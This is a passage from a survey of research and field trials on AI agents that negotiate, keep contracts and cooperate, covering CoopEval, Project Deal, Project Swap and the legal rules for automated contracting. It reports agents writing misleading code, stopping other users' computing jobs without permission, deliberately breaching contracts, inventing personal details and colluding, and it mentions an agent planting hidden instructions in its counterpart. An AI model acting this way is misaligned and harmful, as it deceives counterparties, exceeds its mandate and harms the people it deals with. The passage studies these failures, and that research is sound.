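Two agents can sometimes make a deal hold without fines if each can see how the other will decide. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that chooses its move after reading the other player's program. One such program keeps the deal if the other is identical to it and breaks the deal otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 4. If one player switches to a different program, its partner's program breaks the deal, and the player that switched gets at most 3. The pair is a program equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing its program alone.

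This works even if the players meet only once, as long as the program each player discloses is the one that runs. But the rule is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will break the deal if one has an extra space in its code. A more useful program would have to work out how the other one behaves.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with comments and informative class names removed. It was still right 84.2% of the time with all the names in the code replaced by meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising famous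 strategies by name.

The question was narrow, however. A program that always cooperates, one that retaliates against cheating, and one that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh would all get the same label, although an agent deciding whether to trust a partner needs to tell them apart.

In a further experiment, Kimi-K2 agents wrote programs that played against each other, and revised them after reading the opponent's previous program. Agents instructed to deceive where it helped, for example by writing misleading code, did not substantially outscore their opponents in either the prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and ten runs per pairing. It also applies only if an agent hands its decision over to code that others can inspect, because a language model is much harder to read than a short program.

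### Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these remedies using the same models and games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four social dilemmas against each other, and each was told to maximise its own points.

One remedy was a mediator, software that can choose moves for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator might keep the deal for both players if both delegate to it, but break it for a player that delegates alone. Delegating therefore never leaves a player worse off. Agents proposed their own mediators or contracts, voted on them, and decided whether to use the winner. The software enforced any payments.

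The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column is for a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Remedy | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not tested |
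| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract with payments | 80% | 100% |

All four remedies can support full cooperation in theory, so the large differences in results come from how the models used them. Contracts did better than mediators, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was in their interest, though the margins of error for the two remedies overlap. Selection removed much of this difference by making the weaker models rarer. The last column therefore describes a market where owners abandon agents that earn little, and a new or poorly designed agent could still do badly in it.

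Reputation worked worst. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Giving them more history, including how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, did not help. An agent could in principle use this information to tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment, but the models did not seem to use it well.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

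If every user delegates to the same mediator, one agent makes all the decisions, so there are no agreements between agents to keep. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table gives results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

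| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a particular user's request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as a team did.

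Many of the teams' failures happened before the agents had made any agreement. When the number of users sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the user's request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen the request by the time it ordered only 47–67% of the time. In the remaining cases, the request arrived too late or went unread.

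GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the group's total score is a poor measure of whether agents respected each other's users. According to a Claude judge, Claude teams made at least one claim about a person that they had no evidence for in over half of the group orders and bookings. The researchers did not check the judge's decisions against human ones.

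Some simple rules helped a good deal. When software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of previously failed runs, compared with 46% when those runs were repeated without the rule. Letting only one lead agent place the order made almost no difference. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent without those instructions.

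A single agent shared by all users is therefore not always better. It also requires all of them to reveal their requests and accept its priorities, which rivals may refuse to do. Patients at one clinic might agree, but a buyer and a seller would have to trust the shared agent with their reservation prices.

### Written contracts that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) simulates business partners who sign a detailed contract and rely on each other to carry it out. The contracts are for catering and run for 11 weeks. The customer makes payments, and the supplier buys ingredients and delivers meals while prices change and food spoils. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiated the contracts in free text, and Gemini 3.6 Flash then translated the terms into prices, quantities and dates.

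The researchers tested whether models would keep prepared contracts with a rule-based partner that complied until it saw a breach. They told the models to maximise their own returns. As suppliers, Claude broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT in 29% and Gemini in 16%. A rule-based supplier that tried to comply still failed in 3% of games, so bad luck explains few of these breaches. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easier to meet.

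As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol was the first to break the contract in 90% of games, although it complied in 83% of turns. It typically paid on time until all the meals had arrived, then withheld the last payment. The supplier had nothing left to withhold by then, which is the last-round problem of repeated games. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of suppliers'. A deliberate breach is not necessarily a lie, because these models had not negotiated the contracts they broke.

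Forbidding the models to breach first, or telling them about repeated dealings with the partner, cut breaches to between 3% and 13% of games but also lowered the models' returns. As suppliers, they then earned much less than the rule-based complier, so they seem to have been bad at fulfilling contracts profitably as well as unwilling to fulfill them. An owner who cares only about profit would have a reason to omit such instructions, which is an argument for penalties that don't depend on the owner's prompt.

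### What does "reasonable support" require?

Suppose France promises Italy "reasonable support" against Austria, then supports a minor Italian attack and ignores the main one. Italy may call this a breach, and France may say it needed its army elsewhere. Nobody can punish France fairly until someone decides what "reasonable" required. The peace treaties of Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem because a program can determine whether any order violates them.

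Mistakes in interpretation matter most when breaches are rare. Suppose agents keep 997 of every 1,000 agreements, about the rate of the Learned Deviator, and a judge catches all three breaches but wrongly flags 2% of the kept agreements. The judge will accuse about 20 innocent agents along with the three guilty ones. If every accusation led to sanctions for the rest of the game, punishment would destroy far more cooperation than it protected. The software that Wongkamjan and colleagues used on Diplomacy messages also raised many false alarms.

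*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared free text with terms that a machine can check. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, and each has to pay a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards neither can reach the goal alone. They can promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they may later refuse. Across six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, an average of 32% of these promised payments failed because the player refused or had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

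Before the game, players could negotiate a contract over specific squares. In one version, a judge model turned the conversation into a list of squares, payers and colours. Once both players confirmed the list, the software made the payments automatically. In the free-text version, the judge reread the whole conversation at each turn and decided whether it covered the proposed move. The next table covers boards where each player needs two chips from the other.

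| | No contract | Free text | Checkable list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players reach the goal | 61% | 46% | 79% |
| Further payment deals proposed per game | | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Further payment deals accepted per game | | 0.7 | 1.4 |

A free-text contract was worse than no contract at all. Players who had one seem to have believed that the conversation had settled more than it had. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, around 2.6 per game, but the two players needed four between them, so they still had to make further deals. Those with free-text contracts made fewer. When they refused a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with a list. Misreadings by the judge are probably not the main reason for the worse results, since the researchers found it highly accurate.

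A list makes the gaps easier to see, but the experiment changed more than the format. Only players with a list had to read and confirm a summary of the terms. The difference might have been smaller if free-text players had also had to read and confirm a summary in plain English.

Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise terms may work badly when events are hard to foresee. If a supplier's lorry breaks down, a caterer that must deliver "40 meals" is in breach, while one that must make "reasonable efforts" may not be. Explicit clauses can cover some of these cases, for example by allowing a substitute dish or moving a missed delivery to the following week. Sajja and colleagues' agents rarely included such clauses unless told to, and the clauses they then added did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to fulfil.

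## Field trials and agents already in use

Most negotiation experiments use imaginary goods, so nobody loses their own property in a bad deal. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an experiment with its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the trial and its results.

### A week of trading

Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers from the San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each volunteer's answers became their agent's instructions, and each volunteer got $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software gave them turns at random, and on its turn an agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. Offers had no set format, and the agents could not consult their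 owners.

In one exchange, an agent advertised a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The buyer's agent, whose owner had asked it to talk like an exasperated cowboy, pointed out that the tyres and latch needed work and offered $55. They settled on $65.

In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The trial shows that agents can reach deals over real goods in free text. Because Anthropic organised the exchange and settled the payments itself, the trial did not test whether anyone would keep a deal that nobody enforced.

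### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In the real one and one of the others, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the remaining two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants did not know that the models differed. Random assignment meant that people with Opus agents did not, on average, have better belongings or more sensible asking prices. The same items were also on offer in every market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same object. It estimated

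price = level for the item + level for the market + a × (seller has Opus) + b × (buyer has Opus)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Across 782 sales, a was $2.68 and b was −$2.45. An item that two Haiku agents would trade for $20 would therefore sell at these prices:

| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku seller** | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| **Opus seller** | $22.68 | $20.23 |

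A better agent gains money for its owner at the other side's expense. If both sides upgrade, the price hardly moves under the equation, which adds the two effects together. The amounts are small, but so were the prices, which had a median of $12 and an average of $20.05. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents, a large difference given that the average participant took part in between five and six deals per market.

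Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got an average of $3.64 more. The gap was much larger in the most striking examples: Opus sold the folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it for $38, while a laboratory-grown ruby sold for $65 and $35. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. These averages cover different items, and the $5.55 gap between them is more than twice the equation's estimate of the effect of the buyer's model.

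Even the estimates from the equation may reflect more than haggling. Each person got a model at random, but the deals that went through were not random, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have found better opportunities in the first place.

### What the owners noticed

Before learning which market was real, participants saw their results from all four. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

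The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Only 28 of the people who ranked their results had used Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen of them preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. Some participants may also have noticed the prices but cared more about which items they got.

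Outside an experiment, an owner would be even less likely to notice, because they would see only one result. The simulated contests between unequal agents raised the same concern.

### Instructions to haggle hard

Some participants asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for aggressive tactics. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not clearly more likely to sell.

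This comparison is weaker than the one between models because participants chose their own instructions. Its result also seems to conflict with the MIT competition, where results varied widely with the instructions. But the MIT competitors all used the same model and tried to write the best possible instructions, whereas Anthropic's employees made a few remarks in a short interview. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompted their agents did affect performance.

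### Invented details and unwanted purchases

One participant's agent offered a free day with her dog. Another agent, writing to accept, apologised for its slow reply, saying "life got busy with moving into my new place", and mentioned a long story about a chair. It had made these details up. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online and had lost track of the fact that it was an agent. Cicero's message about its girlfriend probably had a similar cause.

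The dog outing went ahead and nobody was worse off. The same habit could do harm if an agent invented a second buyer or a recent repair, because the other side might pay more. Anthropic does not report how often its agents made things up, so their rate of false statements can't be compared with the rates in the simulated contests.

Another agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had correctly worked out his taste, but it had not learned from a short interview that he already owned that snowboard. Another employee told her agent, Claude, to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it bought the ping-pong balls.

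The trial was also an easy test in other ways. The participants were volunteers from one company who traded with colleagues using money the company had given them. Both models came from the same family, which may have made negotiation between the agents unusually easy. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive, and expects that businesses might have very different incentives, such as to design offers that catch an agent's attention or to plant instructions for it. The participants, 46% of whom said they would pay for such a service, work for the company that would sell it.

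### Trading books for somebody you hardly know

A second trial looked more closely at how well agents understood the people they represented. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid, reports 201 participants.

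Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with one the person's agent made after a five-minute chat. The two agreed on which book should come first in 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is still a weak basis for trading.

Suppose two agents swap books because each thinks its owner would prefer the other book, and each judgement is independently right 61% of the time. Both owners will be better off after 37% of swaps, and both will be worse off after 15%. Real trades may turn out better than this, since an agent can hold out for a book it is more confident about. But even an agent that negotiates perfectly can get the wrong book if it misjudges what its owner wants. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents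 lacked information about the people they represented.

An agent can ask more questions to learn what a person wants, but people cannot always explain their preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) created two Claude Opus 4.5 agents for each participant, one that learned from what the person said they wanted and one that learned from choices the person had already made. The agents that learned from choices did better overall, although the results varied a lot from person to person. A few choices can fit many different preferences, so this method needs a good record of the person's past choices. A personal agent with access to someone's purchases might have one.

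### Ruthless agents and better models

Anthropic reran every book market dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Colliander, half of the agents in the trial were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Ruthlessness improved an agent's result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus improved it six times as much.

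The first trial had found no detectable benefit from aggressive instructions. The two results are compatible, because an effect as small as 0.02 would be hard to detect in a single week of trading among 69 people and much easier to detect in dozens of reruns. Both trials suggest that the choice of model matters more than tactics, at least among Claude models trading with each other. Opus may have done better because it haggles more skilfully, because it learns more about a person from the same chat, or both.

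Some cooperative agents knowingly accepted a book their person had ranked lower so that every participant would get one, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). Most people would probably approve of this in an office book swap, but an owner who was paying for an agent might not.

### Agents that negotiate with people

Companies were using software to negotiate with suppliers before current language models existed. In the best-known case, Walmart had a chatbot from the company Pactum negotiate with smaller suppliers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a Canadian pilot, the chatbot reached agreements with 64% of 89 suppliers and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%. These are the company's figures, and they do not show what a human buyer would have obtained from the same suppliers. People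 answered for the suppliers, so the pilot also provides little evidence about negotiations in which both sides use agents.

People can be harder on an agent than another agent would be. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a version of Claude called Claudius. Employees goaded it into selling them products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Like the agent with the new home, Claudius made up a human life for itself, claiming at one point to be a person in a blue blazer. Unlike the agents in Project Deal, which mostly looked for things to buy, the shop's customers were looking for weaknesses. The two projects used different models and instructions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

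Agents also negotiate with businesses on behalf of consumers. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) interviewed Zach Shefska, the head of CarEdge, which offers car buyers automated negotiation with dealerships. Kern asks whether a business should be allowed to refuse to deal with a customer's agent. A dealership can decide which prices to disclose, through which channels and on what conditions, so it could keep an agent from getting the information it needs. CarEdge has a commercial interest in the answer. Still, laboratory experiments leave this problem out, because their rules guarantee every agent a partner that will talk to it.

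### Personal agents

In 2026, several large AI companies launched agents that handle everyday tasks for individuals. Anthropic introduced Claude Duet in October as a preview for paying subscribers in the United States. Duet's rivals include OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. International Business Times' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet To Challenge OpenAI And Meta* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Duet can misjudge which tasks deserve attention.

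A personal agent that can write email and spend money might bargain with a seller's agent even if nobody designed it to. But there is little public evidence about how personal agents interact with each other. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网), citing the Financial Times, reported in October that AI companies had begun to consider letting personal agents talk to each other to haggle over prices, resolve customer service disputes or seek better pay. This suggests that such conversations were still largely at the planning stage.

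Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published two months before Duet's launch, reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear response. They struggle when they have to treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. An agent on the other side of a negotiation is a peer of this kind. The research, which used groups of Claude agents, found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

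### Who is bound by the deal

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot owe money or be sued. If its agreement binds anyone, it binds the people or companies it acted for. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a commentary on a legal technology website, notes that the employees in Project Deal gave their agents a general mandate in a short interview and did not approve individual deals. A lawyer would therefore ask whether the owner had authorised a particular purchase. The commentary suggests that the agent that bought the second snowboard arguably exceeded its mandate.

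The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template that has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under this one, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the automated systems did. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it to carry them out.

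An exception covers surprises. The other side may not rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew this or should have known. Three cases show how this might work:

- A seller's agent has no way of knowing that the buyer already owns the same snowboard, so the buyer would probably have to pay.
- A faulty agent offers a $1,000 bicycle for $1. A buyer should realise that the owner did not intend this, so the owner could probably refuse to hand it over.
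- An agent plants hidden instructions that make its counterpart accept a terrible price. Whoever planted them knows that the other owner did not expect this, and should not be able to rely on the deal.

The third case would be harder if the attacker's owner did not know what the agent was doing. A court would have to decide whether the owner "should have known" about a tactic that the agent chose by itself. In the MIT competition, a person wrote the instructions for the agent that used this attack, but an agent that learns from rewards could discover it on its own.

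Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that lets programs form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. Section 10(b) allows individuals to undo a mistake they made when dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it and they act promptly. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a framework for testing agents against legal duties, treats this right as a minimum that a contract cannot take away. But the section covers errors by an individual, such as ordering 11 items instead of one, and does not clearly help someone whose own agent made the mistake.

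It is also unclear who bears the loss when an owner has to honour a bad deal. The commentary on Project Deal lists as candidates the company that deployed the agent, the provider of the model and the person who wrote the instructions. The answer may depend largely on the terms of service the user accepted, and Loyal Agents identifies how these terms allocate risk as a separate problem. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". This is too strong for contract law, since both model laws already cover automated deals, but it is a fairer description of the law on an agent's duties to its user and the other side.

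### Loyalty to the client, fairness to the other side

According to Colliander's summary, the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue their clients' interests while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. The report relied on people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. One idea the company had explored was a document signed by the user, much like a power of attorney, that would confirm the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

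A signed mandate would help with some of the problems in the trials. It could set a spending limit, require approval for purchases above a certain price, and state whether the agent may give up some of the owner's gain to be fair. The cooperative agents in Project Swap gave up some of their owners' gain for this reason, on instructions from the experimenters. The owners lost little on average, but an owner who had not agreed to this could reasonably call it disloyal. However, a mandate cannot list every preference, and frequent check-ins would make an agent much less convenient.

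Lawyers are an imperfect model for honesty because their professional rules permit some bluffing. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to others while representing a client. Under the rule's official comment, however, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact. A lawyer could therefore probably write "I can go no higher" while holding a larger budget, as the Qwen3 buyer did with a seller of cologne, but inventing a rival offer would normally break the rule.

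The convention works among lawyers because they know not to take such statements literally. An agent that took them at face value would lose money for its owner, and one that doubted everything would miss the honest information that helps two sides find a good deal. A rule for agents could be stricter and forbid false statements about limits too. Agents could still decline to reveal their limits, which would protect their owners' bargaining position without lying. But they might do worse against agents that were free to bluff, so a company that adopted the rule alone could put its users at a disadvantage.

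Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client, and with brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. With certification, owners could also learn how good their agent was before relying on it, which the Project Deal participants did not know.

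Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of the MIT competition and now teaches at Harvard Business School, told the Financial Times that capable models could bring negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. She added that differences in bargaining power could instead grow if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources.
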